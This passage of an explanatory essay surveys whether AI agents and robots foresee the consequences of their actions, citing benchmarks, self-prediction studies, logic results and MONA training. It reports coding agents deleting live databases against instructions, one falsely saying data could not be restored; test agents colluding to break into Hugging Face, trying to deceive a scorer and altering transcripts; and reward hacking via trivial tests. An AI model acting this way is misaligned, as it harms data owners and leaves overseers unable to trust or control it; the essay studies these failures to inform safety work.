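The robot can go wrong here in three ways. If its model includes smoke and windows but not papers, it makes no prediction about the papers. If the model includes the papers but predicts that they will stay where they are, the prediction is wrong. The robot may also predict the mess correctly and open the window anyway, because it considers only the smoke when choosing what to do. Each failure needs a different remedy, but the papers end up in the spill in all three cases, so engineers can't tell from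 the outcome alone which failure to fix.

### Agents with a perfect simulator

In January 2026, Qian and colleagues reported a test of whether agents would use good predictions if they had them. They tested nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The models had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way through a three-dimensional scene, move objects with a simulated robot arm and play Sokoban.

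At each turn, an agent could either take a real action or try one out in a simulator, which was an exact copy of the environment. The simulator returned the accurate result and left the real environment unchanged, so the agents had something like Winfield's consequence engine with no errors in its physics. The researchers ran the tasks with the simulator hidden from the agents, optional, and compulsory. The table compares the hidden and optional conditions, averaged over all four tasks.

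| Model | Success, simulator hidden | Success, simulator optional | Episodes in which the model used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53.2% |
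| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 6.6% |

Access to the simulator lowered the average for six models. Only the two models in the GPT-5 family improved, and their gains were small. Qian and colleagues report losses of up to 5%, although Llama 4 Maverick's average fell by eight percentage points. The usage rates imply 684 episodes per model, so GPT-5's gain of one point is about seven episodes and could easily be chance. Maverick's loss is probably too large to be chance.

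Performance fell further when the researchers made simulation compulsory. Part of the reason may be that, in the procedure they describe, a simulated action uses up one of a limited number of turns, just as a real one does. An agent that has to simulate every move therefore gets only half as many real moves.

But the agents also misused about 15% of the simulator rollouts. Many kept replanning after each simulation without making progress. Others used the simulator to confirm a single guess when they could have compared several options. Agents succeeded less often in episodes with more simulator calls. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign of unresolved confusion, but agents may also make more calls in harder episodes.

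The same study also included a separate set of questions about pictures, for which models could use Wan2.1, a model that generates video, as a simulator. Five of the nine models used it for fewer than 1% of the questions, and GPT-5 never did. Ignoring it may have been sensible, since accuracy was nearly the same with and without it, and flaws in its images sometimes confused the models.

The results therefore give good evidence that a correct prediction does not automatically improve an agent's choices. They don't include Claude or Gemini models, or any model newer than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They also measure success at the assigned task, so they don't show whether an agent would use a simulator to look for harm outside that task.

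In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied what a forecast should contain. They trained a world model to advise Claude Sonnet 4.5, which proposed an action, received a forecast, then kept or changed the action. On ScienceWorld, a text-based test environment, the agent succeeded in 54.6% of tasks without help. Forecasts of only the next observation raised this to 58.5%, and forecasts up to the next intermediate goal raised it to 66.7%. On a set of website tasks, though, forecasts running to the end of the task lowered success from 72.7% to 71.1%, perhaps because errors accumulated.

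In a sample of forecasts, 76.8% of those that led the agent to change its action predicted failure or a lack of progress, compared with 29.0% of those that left the action unchanged. Wang and colleagues then trained a version of the forecaster that gives advice only when it predicts a failure. With it, the agent succeeded in 78.9% of the ScienceWorld tasks and 80.4% of the website tasks.

This large improvement shows that an agent can benefit from another system's foresight. But the adviser learned from the agent's earlier successes and failures in the same environments, so it may not recognize a danger that has never come up there. It also learned to warn of failure at the task, so it may miss a harmful side effect that doesn't interfere with the task.

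### Hazards that robots do not notice

*IS-Bench* (2025) comes closer to testing foresight about side effects. It gives simulated household robots ordinary chores during which risks arise, and checks whether the robots deal with them. Even the most advanced agents struggled to do this consistently. Their main difficulty appeared to be noticing the risks, so in most failures they probably made no prediction rather than a wrong one. When the agents reasoned explicitly about safety, they behaved more safely but completed fewer chores.

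In this simulator only the agent's own actions change the surroundings, so the test can't include a resident who walks in while the floor is wet. A robot that did well on the test might still miss hazards that arise when people move about.

*SafeAgentBench* (2024) includes tasks in which the instruction itself is hazardous. The best of nine agent designs refused only 10% of these tasks, and five refused none, although the danger should be easier to recognize when it is in the instruction.

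An agent can also fail at a hazardous task without refusing it, either because it avoids the danger or because it plans badly. SafeAgentBench separates the two with a simple model:

P(success at a hazardous task it has not refused) = θ(1 − α)

Here θ is the agent's planning ability, and α is its tendency to avoid the hazard. Suppose an agent completes 60% of safe tasks and 54% of the hazardous tasks it accepts. Then θ is 0.6 and α is only 0.1, so most of its failures at hazardous tasks come from poor planning. The calculation assumes that safe and hazardous tasks are equally difficult. Without such a correction, an agent that plans poorly looks safer than it is. Giving it a better planner could make it more dangerous.

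Agents have done somewhat better in later tests. *SafeMind* (2025) tested one agent design, LLM-Planner, on GPT-4o. The agent refused 37.0% of the hazardous tasks with detailed instructions but only 13.3% of those with more abstract ones. In longer tasks with a safety requirement, it left half incomplete and finished 42% safely and 8% unsafely, so 16% of the tasks it finished were done unsafely.

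### Forecasts that are wrong

ASIMOV, a series of tests from Google DeepMind, measures how well AI models understand physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced the series, reports that roboticists in 2009 said they could not build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws are in English. By 2025, models accepted instructions in English, but researchers knew much less about how well the models understood physical safety than about how well they used language.

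For the second version, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) used descriptions of real injuries from about 100 American hospitals with emergency departments. AI models turned these into text scenarios and videos, and people supplied the reference answers. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), one question is how severe the most likely injury would be after the robot carried out a particular action. This tests prediction directly, but a correct answer doesn't show that the robot would make the same prediction unprompted or then choose a different action.

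Another part of the test gives a model safety instructions for a particular robot body, such as limits on force and reach, and checks whether it follows them. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, reports that every major model broke these limits at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The violation rate does not show whether a model misjudged the weight of a box in the picture, for example, or judged it correctly and disregarded the limit.

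In July 2026 Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the model that directs a robot's overall behaviour can refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is possible and ask a person for help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The announcement gives no scores on the test. It describes Gemini Robotics ER 2 as the company's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and detecting people nearby.

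ER 2 can stop a robot when someone comes too close, and it monitors video to catch spills and slips during a task, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. Both abilities should prevent injuries, but neither requires much foresight. The robot reacts to a person who is already close or a spill that has already happened, much as Wiener's bottle factory could stop when its warehouse was full.

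Researchers can check forecasts more easily in software, because running a program soon shows what a change has done. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train coding agents to predict the results of their actions. Before every action, the agent summarizes the situation in one sentence and predicts whether its next check will pass and whether the command will run without errors. It also states whether it trusts this forecast or abstains.

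In one example of the benefit of forecasting, a program has 242 tests, one of which fails. Changing a function's output makes that test pass but breaks three other parts of the program that call the same function. An agent that only reviews what it has done so far submits the change, while an agent that forecasts the effect of the edit notices the problem, chooses another repair and passes all 242 tests.

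During training, the agent earns α points for a trusted forecast that turns out to be right, loses γ points for a trusted forecast that is wrong, and pays a small fixed cost for abstaining. Ge and colleagues set the penalty at

γ = αq / (1 − q)

where *q* is the target accuracy. With α at 1 and *q* at 0.8, γ is 4, and an agent that is right with probability *p* expects *p* − 4(1 − *p*) points from trusting its forecast. This is positive only if *p* is above 80%. If abstaining costs half a point, trusting becomes the better choice at 70%, so the agent can't avoid all penalties by never committing itself.

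The method raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, from 25.0% to 57.2%. A model with similar training but no forecasts reached about 51%, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning in general, and the forecasts added about six points. Forecast accuracy rose from 44% to 69% during training.

This is the most direct evidence so far that training can teach a language model to predict the effects of its own actions. But the forecasts cover only what a check can report. If an edit deletes customer records and no test covers those records, the agent can forecast every test result correctly and still fail to foresee the harm.

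### Predictions that do not affect the choice

A model may also have the information it needs and act against it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a nine-by-nine grid, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It saw the whole grid at each step, and its moves always had predictable results.

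The researchers used probes to estimate what the model represented about its situation, and inferred from its choices how much value it placed on each state. From these they calculated the gap between belief and action:

R = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the chosen move)

The gap is the expected value of the best action minus that of the action the agent takes. If moving right has an expected value of 2 and moving up has 1.5, an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.5. Both values depend on the model's own estimated beliefs and preferences, so an agent that misreads the grid but chooses the best action given that misreading has a gap of zero.

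Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to choose immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The gap was slightly larger, at 0.514 and 0.288, in the 2,465 decisions where the probes read every part of the situation correctly, so a mistaken picture of the grid can't explain all of it. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered a separate question about whether the way was blocked.

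The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted the model's moves poorly. The predictions were right 29.2% of the time before the model reasoned and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The collisions are more direct evidence, but there are only three. Similarly, the chess network found a winning sacrifice in its middle layers and then played a quieter move. If models sometimes choose actions that they can correctly describe as useless, they may also fail to avoid hazards that they can correctly describe.

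### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it pulled over. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned an external investigation, for which the engineering firm Exponent did the technical analysis. The report consists of a 109-page account by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, mostly about who knew and said what, and the 86-page technical analysis, with redactions (Koopman, 2024). According to Cruise, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because the department said Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the next morning.

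Before the first collision, the taxi accurately tracked both the woman and the other car, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. It slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her. The investigators concluded that it could not have predicted the accident. If they are right, its failure to do so was not a software fault, since no system could have predicted the accident from the information available.

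The dragging was avoidable. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's findings that the taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. It classified the crash as a side impact and therefore pulled over, when it should have made an emergency stop.

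Even a perfect simulation at that point would not have predicted the injury, because the taxi's picture of the road had nobody under the car. But the findings don't show that the taxi made a prediction. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, quotes Cruise's explanation that its collision detection system could cause a car to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed still. This sounds more like a fixed response to one type of collision than the result of a simulation. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

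### Coding agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, who had told it to make no changes without his permission. When he asked why, the agent wrote that it had panicked. It also told him he could not restore the data, but he did.

The agent's explanation is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a plausible account of an earlier action without a record of the calculation that produced the action. The agent may have failed to predict that its command would erase the data, predicted that the command was harmless, or predicted the loss and gone ahead. Its claim about restoring the data was clearly a wrong prediction, but it made that claim after the damage.

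Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, described a similar loss in early 2026. He was using Anthropic's Claude Code to remove duplicate computing resources, and it also destroyed the platform's live database. The agent was working from a configuration record of the live system, which it mistook for a record of the duplicates. A forecast based on this record would have been wrong, just as the taxi's would have been. His account doesn't show whether the agent forecast anything beyond the removal of the duplicates.

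People can prevent most such losses without settling these questions. After Lemkin's case, Replit began separating test databases from live ones, which protects the data whether or not the agent foresees what its commands will do. Grigorev decided to review destructive commands himself.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Investigators had much more evidence about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined a break-in that lasted several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of their written reasoning.

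Each agent had to exploit one particular flaw in a program and submit a secret code as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Within hours, agents with impossible tasks had found another way to get the codes. They did not submit the codes, because they predicted from a paper about the test that a scoring system would check how they had got each one and disqualify them.

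As METR understands it, this prediction was wrong because OpenAI had not included such a check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes they already had. They kept trying to find out how the scoring worked and how to deceive it. This search led to the break-in, and METR concludes that the agents were mainly looking for information about the scoring system rather than a copy of the answers.

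The agents looked quite far ahead in matters that affected their scores. They warned newcomers not to look at the codes, because they expected the scoring system to search each transcript for the first appearance of the code. Some set up automatic signals that would send information about the scoring to the other agents after their own runs had ended. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances, to learn something useful to the group.

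These agents are the clearest example here of recognizing consequences outside the task and disregarding them. METR found that they realized the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they expected research into cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help the other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board in this period quickly took part. One agent in the same circumstances judged the activity malicious and decided not to participate, according to a passage of the report quoted in a reader's comment under the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

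However, an agent could write that the attack was wrong without predicting what would happen to Hugging Face or the people whose data it held. METR's finding shows that better foresight alone would probably not have stopped most of these agents, but it doesn't show how much of the damage each of them expected.

It also does not show how common such behaviour is. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some situations, which may have made them more likely to follow one another's requests.

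Earlier, on 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in a software store that OpenAI's agents relied on, and the company began a security investigation. The outage didn't help the agents, so they may not have foreseen the combined effect of so many requests. But METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, which is too little to tell.

The later transcripts are also incomplete evidence. Agents altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, and the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that made mistakes. Even an unaltered transcript may not show when a model settles on an action. In the grid experiments, Okcu and colleagues could tell which move gpt-oss-20b would make a median of 523 tokens before its written reasoning committed to one.

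## Can a machine predict a future that depends on its own choice?

Okcu and colleagues predicted gpt-oss-20b's moves from outside, without giving the model any of their inferences. A machine that forecasts the results of its own actions has a harder job, because its forecast helps determine its choice, which is part of the future it is forecasting. Logicians have proved that no machine can do this perfectly in every case, but the proofs are easy to overinterpret.

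### A simulator that contains itself

If a robot runs a complete simulation of the room it is in, the simulation has to contain the robot and its simulation, and so on without end. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys this and other problems of a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about.

Winfield's consequence engine avoids this regress by leaving itself out of its simulations. The simulated robot has the real one's code for moving to a point and steering around obstacles, but it lacks the separate high-level controller that chooses the point, so it can't change its destination (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018, *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*).

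Simulating the engine as well would take far too long. If the simulated robot also made a decision every half second, each of the engine's 30 ten-second simulations would contain 20 decisions, and each decision would need 30 simulations of its own. These 18,000 second-level simulations would take five minutes. A third level would take about two days.

The shortcut works well enough in a simple setting. Blum and his co-authors had a robot cross a corridor where five other robots were wandering. Using only its obstacle-avoidance reflexes, the robot spent 25% of its time too close to another robot. With the engine, it spent 2%, but its route was 37% longer.

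A simulated robot that can't change its plan runs into dangers that the real one would avoid. Blum and colleagues note that a simulation running far enough ahead would almost certainly end in danger whatever the robot did, so the robot would be paralysed. They suggest giving less weight to dangers further in the future. The problem probably arises partly because the simulated robot never picks a new destination when it detects danger ahead.

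The omission matters more when two robots have engines. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) describes five runs in which two such robots approached each other, each predicting that the other would carry straight on. They passed easily in four runs, usually because one turned first. In the fifth, both turned at the same moment into each other's path and had to sidestep again, as people sometimes do on a pavement. If each robot instead modelled the other as having an engine, each engine would have to simulate the other simulating it, and if they did this by running each other's code, they would never finish.

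Winfield argued in 2014 that an engine's mistakes cannot make a robot less safe than it would be without the engine, because the engine only removes options. If it wrongly allows a dangerous action, the robot might have taken that action anyway, and if it wrongly rules out a safe one, the robot is merely too cautious. The argument overlooks the case where the engine makes both mistakes, ruling out the safe action and leaving only the dangerous one.

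### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a calculating machine could not fully predict its own future states, even if classical physics fixed everything in advance. The machine would need a complete and current description of itself, but recording that description changes the machine, so the description is out of date by the time it is finished. This rules out only complete self-prediction, so a robot can still forecast when its battery will run down.

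In 1960, Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, applied a similar idea to choices. Suppose a scientist examines a woman's brain and correctly calculates that she will order tea. If she reads the forecast and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the scientist examined, and she may order coffee. The scientist could look for a forecast that would come true if she believed it, but that forecast might be false if she didn't. MacKay concluded that she would not be bound to accept any forecast of her choice as certain, however predictable she was to an observer who didn't tell her the forecast.

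Whether any announced forecast can come true depends on how its subject responds. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road before it is built. The builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else, so no map they see can be correct. If someone instead does whatever a forecaster predicts, every forecast comes true, and the forecaster can control that person by choosing which forecast to announce.

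A robot's prediction about its own choice can influence that choice. If the robot predicts that it will turn left, and turns left because of the prediction, the prediction is correct but gives no reason to think that turning left was a good idea.

### A program that does the opposite

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, apply a famous proof to a machine that must judge another program. In their example, an engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch. A robot must detain her if the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. The robot has the full source code, and nothing in the code is random, so the robot has all the information that determines the one right answer. Even so, no robot controlled by a computer program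 can give the right answer for every possible piece of software.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. It goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a program, Judge, that always answers this question correctly.
2. A program is a piece of text, so a program can receive its own code as input.
3. Using Judge, write another program, Contrary. When Contrary receives a program's code, it asks Judge whether that program stops when given its own code. If Judge answers yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Judge answers no, Contrary stops.
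4. Now give Contrary its own code. If Judge says that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever. If Judge says that it will run forever, Contrary stops.
5. Judge is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. In a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's code, the diagonal shows what each program does with its own code. Contrary does the opposite of each entry on the diagonal.

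The railway problem is at least as hard. The engineer could write switch software that simulates another program for as many steps as the software's input is long, and misdirects the train if that program stops within those steps. To know whether the switch is safe on all inputs, the robot would have to know whether the other program ever stops. A guarantee that the software always responds quickly doesn't help, because each simulation is already short. The difficulty comes from the unlimited number of possible inputs.

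The result still allows much useful prediction. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that Judge can be right about a great many programs, though they note that "most programs" is surprisingly hard to define when there are infinitely many. Judge can also, in principle, answer questions with a time limit. It can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps. A robot that only needed to know what the switch would do with today's signals could test it on those signals.

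Judge can also avoid mistakes by answering only when it has a proof. Englert and his co-authors similarly recommend requiring manufacturers of real machines to supply a proof of correctness that a computer can check. In the railway story, the robot would hold the engineer until she proved that her software was safe, so it might detain an innocent person who couldn't prove it. The impossibility proof also doesn't rule out predicting with probabilities. A forecaster that gives many events a 90% chance is doing well if about nine in ten of them happen.

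Contrary, the robot that does the opposite of what it forecasts, must compute the forecast before it acts, so if it acts within a second it can't defy a forecast that takes an hour. But a robot's forecast of its own choice is useful only if it arrives before the choice, and then the robot has time to defy it. Few robots have any reason to do so, and the proof doesn't show that an ordinary robot will be wrong about itself.

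Englert and his co-authors use their theorem to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons. The theorem alone gives little support for a ban, because they explicitly make no claim about whether a human guard could do better.

### The five and the ten

To choose well, a machine has to compare what would happen under each of its options, including the ones it won't take. Most planners treat the action as an input that can have any value. The consequence engine, for example, simulates "ahead left" whether or not the real robot is about to go that way. Demski and Garrabrant show what can go wrong if an agent instead treats its choice as a fact about the world that it can work out from its own code.

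Their agent, A, can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the rules of its world, which pay it whatever it takes. It searches for proofs of statements of this form:

"If A takes the 5, it gets *x* dollars, and if A takes the 10, it gets *y* dollars."

The agent takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, and otherwise takes the 10. An agent with enough time to search will take the 5, even though this rule looks safe because the 5 never pays more than the 10.

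The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. With □P meaning "P is provable", it reads:

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. A consistent system can therefore prove that its proofs are reliable only for statements that it can prove anyway, not in general.

Let P be the statement "If A takes the 5, it gets 5 dollars, and if A takes the 10, it gets 0 dollars."

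1. Suppose P is provable. A will find the proof if it searches for long enough.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, A takes the 5.
3. A gets 5 dollars, so the first half of P is true.
4. A does not take the 10. In standard logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. A can prove this by following the same steps, since it knows its own code.
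6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. A finds the proof and takes the 5.

The error is hard to correct because A has not proved anything false. "If A takes the 10, it gets 0 dollars" and "if A takes the 10, it gets 10 dollars" are both true, because A never takes the 10. A chose the 5 because of the first statement, which was true only because A chose the 5. Thinking for longer doesn't help, and A never finds out what would have happened if it had taken the 10.

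The result depends partly on the agent's design, which makes taking the 10 the default. An agent that looked for any proof about its options, starting with the shortest, would quickly find the sensible one and take the 10. But misleading proofs can also be short, and the agent might find one first if the rules of its world were equivalent but harder to analyse.

Probabilities have a similar problem. The probability of getting 10 dollars given that A takes the 10 is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that A takes the 10. If A is certain that it won't take the 10, this is 0/0, which is undefined. If A is slightly uncertain, the division is possible, but the answer can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right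 to end badly because its circuits would be damaged, so it always goes left.

One remedy uses the same trick as Contrary. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), an agent can avoid misleading proofs by being willing to defy a proof that it will take a given action. Suppose A takes the 10 as soon as it proves that it won't. If P were provable, A could combine it with the rule that the 10 pays 10 dollars and deduce that it will not take the 10. It would then take the 10 and get 10 dollars, making P false. The fifth step of the argument fails, so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

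Another remedy is for the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn from what happens. But this teaches it only about unpredictable actions. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's code. A random theft might go unpunished as a freak event, but an applicant who planned to steal regularly would not get the job.

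Demski and Garrabrant's example of the ten-dollar note shows that nobody has a good general account of how people reason about the option they reject. People choose the larger note without difficulty, even if they are sure in advance that they will. The example is not a prediction that future machines will leave ten-dollar notes on the table. Treating the action as a free input is good enough for most robots, but it can fail when something else predicts the robot, such as an identical copy or a person who has read its code, because the robot's choice is then also evidence about their behaviour. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for such agents needs a way to reason about logically impossible suppositions, and they discuss two attempts to provide one.

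### Trusting a later self

Plans that take more than one step also depend on what the machine will do later. The mopping robot that leaves a puddle by the door is relying on coming back to dry it. It needs only good reason to expect that it will do the job sensibly, and doesn't have to predict each movement, just as a driver can plan a route through a strange city without planning every turn of the wheel.

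Löb's theorem implies that a consistent reasoner can't prove that everything it proves is true, so it also can't prove that a later self that reasons in the same way will reach only true conclusions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own beliefs, and it proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

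A machine could trust its later self without proof, but then it might postpone a task forever, always expecting to do it later. Formal results so far avoid both problems only for limited kinds of agent, such as one that stops once an outcome is good enough.

### Reflective oracles and logical induction

An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed reflective oracles, which also answer questions about machines that consult the oracle itself. Reflective oracles handle this self-reference by answering some questions at random.

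Suppose a robot asks an oracle whether it is more likely to go left than right, then goes right if the answer is yes and left if the answer is no. A fixed answer would always be wrong. But if the oracle answers at random, with yes and no equally likely, the robot is equally likely to go left or right. A rock-paper-scissors player similarly avoids being predictable by choosing each move at random a third of the time.

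With such an oracle, agents can reason about themselves and one another without contradiction or endless simulation. But the theory assumes that agents have unlimited computing power and know everything that follows from their beliefs, and engineers can't build the oracle.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and others introduced in 2016, lets an agent be uncertain about what its own beliefs imply. Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal reasoner that knows its own code is already certain what it will do. A logical inductor instead gives probabilities to statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved, including statements about its own behaviour, and revises them as it computes more.

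The standard for these probabilities comes from betting. A bookmaker whose odds are inconsistent can lose money whatever happens, but no real reasoner can make its odds consistent with every logical truth. Logical induction requires only that bettors who use quickly computable strategies can't exploit the odds without limit. The guarantees apply only in the long run, so the odds on any particular day may be poor.

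Accurate probabilities also don't determine how an agent should choose. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that knows it will take the 10 whatever some unknown fact turns out to be, yet might want to commit beforehand to taking the 5. It might do this to keep a secret, as a poker player reveals less by playing good and bad hands the same way. Such an agent would prefer to replace its own decision method.

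### How well language models predict themselves

A language model could predict its own answer by writing the answer, so a test of self-prediction has to prevent this. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes tests in which a model must give the first, second or third word of the answer it would write, without being allowed to reason first. In other tests, the model must predict what it would conclude about an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step, and is told not to solve the dilemma yet.

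*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) reports how well models predict their own broader habits, such as giving in to pushback, misusing a tool or lying under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model did these things under different conditions in nine evaluations, and asked it to predict the rates. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the models saw the exact test items, it rose to 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

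The same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave a correlation of 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. This suggests that models relied on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave rather than on special access to themselves. The largest models showed no clear advantage in self-knowledge. When asked about themselves, models consistently predicted less harmful behaviour than they did for AI agents in general.

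Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions, but the gains did not generalise broadly, and the training changed the behaviour that the models were supposed to predict. Similarly, reading the forecast can change what MacKay's tea drinker chooses.

Models do somewhat better at predicting whether they will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave higher estimates on average to the tasks they could solve. More capable models were generally no better at distinguishing tasks they could solve from those they couldn't, although the Claude models showed signs of improvement.

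In a second experiment, a model received nine offers of work, one after another. For each job it accepted, it earned a dollar if it completed the job and lost a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. A model that accepted every job would earn nothing on average, and one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned by the fifth offer to turn down about half, and it made more money, although it got no better at telling which jobs it could do. For example, suppose a success earns $1 and a failure loses $1. A model estimates a 90% chance of success on half the jobs and completes 65% of them, and estimates a 70% chance on the rest and completes 35%. If it acts on these estimates, it accepts every job and breaks even.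 If it accepts only the jobs it rated at 90%, it earns an average of 30 cents per accepted job, or 15 cents per offer.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. The models lost money mainly because their forecasts were too optimistic, whereas the gpt-oss-20b model in the grid sometimes acted against what it apparently knew.

Ten models then worked on longer programming tasks and estimated their chance of success after each step. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the task. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for models released in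 2026.

Asking a model how good it is at a type of task is also unreliable, according to *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025). Models' accuracy varied widely even between prediction tasks based on the same data, so developers have to test a model on the specific task they want it to do, rather than rely on its record on a similar one.

Barkan and colleagues think poor self-prediction limits some present risks. An agent carrying out a cyberattack may be detected when a step fails, so it would be more dangerous if it could predict which steps would fail. They warn that models could quickly improve at self-prediction.

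## Does a short planning horizon keep a system safe?

Poor self-prediction may make some attacks harder for today's agents to carry out, but nobody chose it as a safeguard. Developers could deliberately limit an agent's foresight to weaken its reasons for gathering resources or preventing people from switching it off. But they can't set a neural network's planning horizon directly, the way Winfield could set the length of his simulations. They can choose what training rewards, but the trained network may still plan further ahead than those rewards extend.

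### How training sets the horizon

Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it led to high reward. Ordinary training credits each action with its immediate reward and all later rewards in the episode, so an agent can learn to give up reward now to gain more later. Myopic training credits each action only with its immediate reward, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0.

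The choice matters most when the reward is flawed. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Suppose a coding agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns up to 1 point for correct tests and up to 1 point for the share of those tests its program passes. Thorough tests earn 0.9 and the program passes 60% of them, for a total of 1.5. Trivial tests also earn 0.9, but the program passes them all, for a total of 1.9.

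Ordinary training therefore favours trivial tests. Myopic training favours neither trivial nor thorough tests, because both earn 0.9 at the first step. In general, a purely myopic agent has no reason to learn any preparation that earns no immediate reward.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way round this at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns from one step at a time, and an overseer supplies the judgement about the future. Training runs as follows:

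1. The agent takes one action, such as writing the tests.
2. It receives any immediate reward, *r*ᴵ.
3. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task and expresses this as a second reward, *r*ᴬ, without looking at what actually happens next.
4. Training makes the action more or less likely according to *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ. Later rewards have no influence on this step.
5. The agent takes its next action, and the process repeats.

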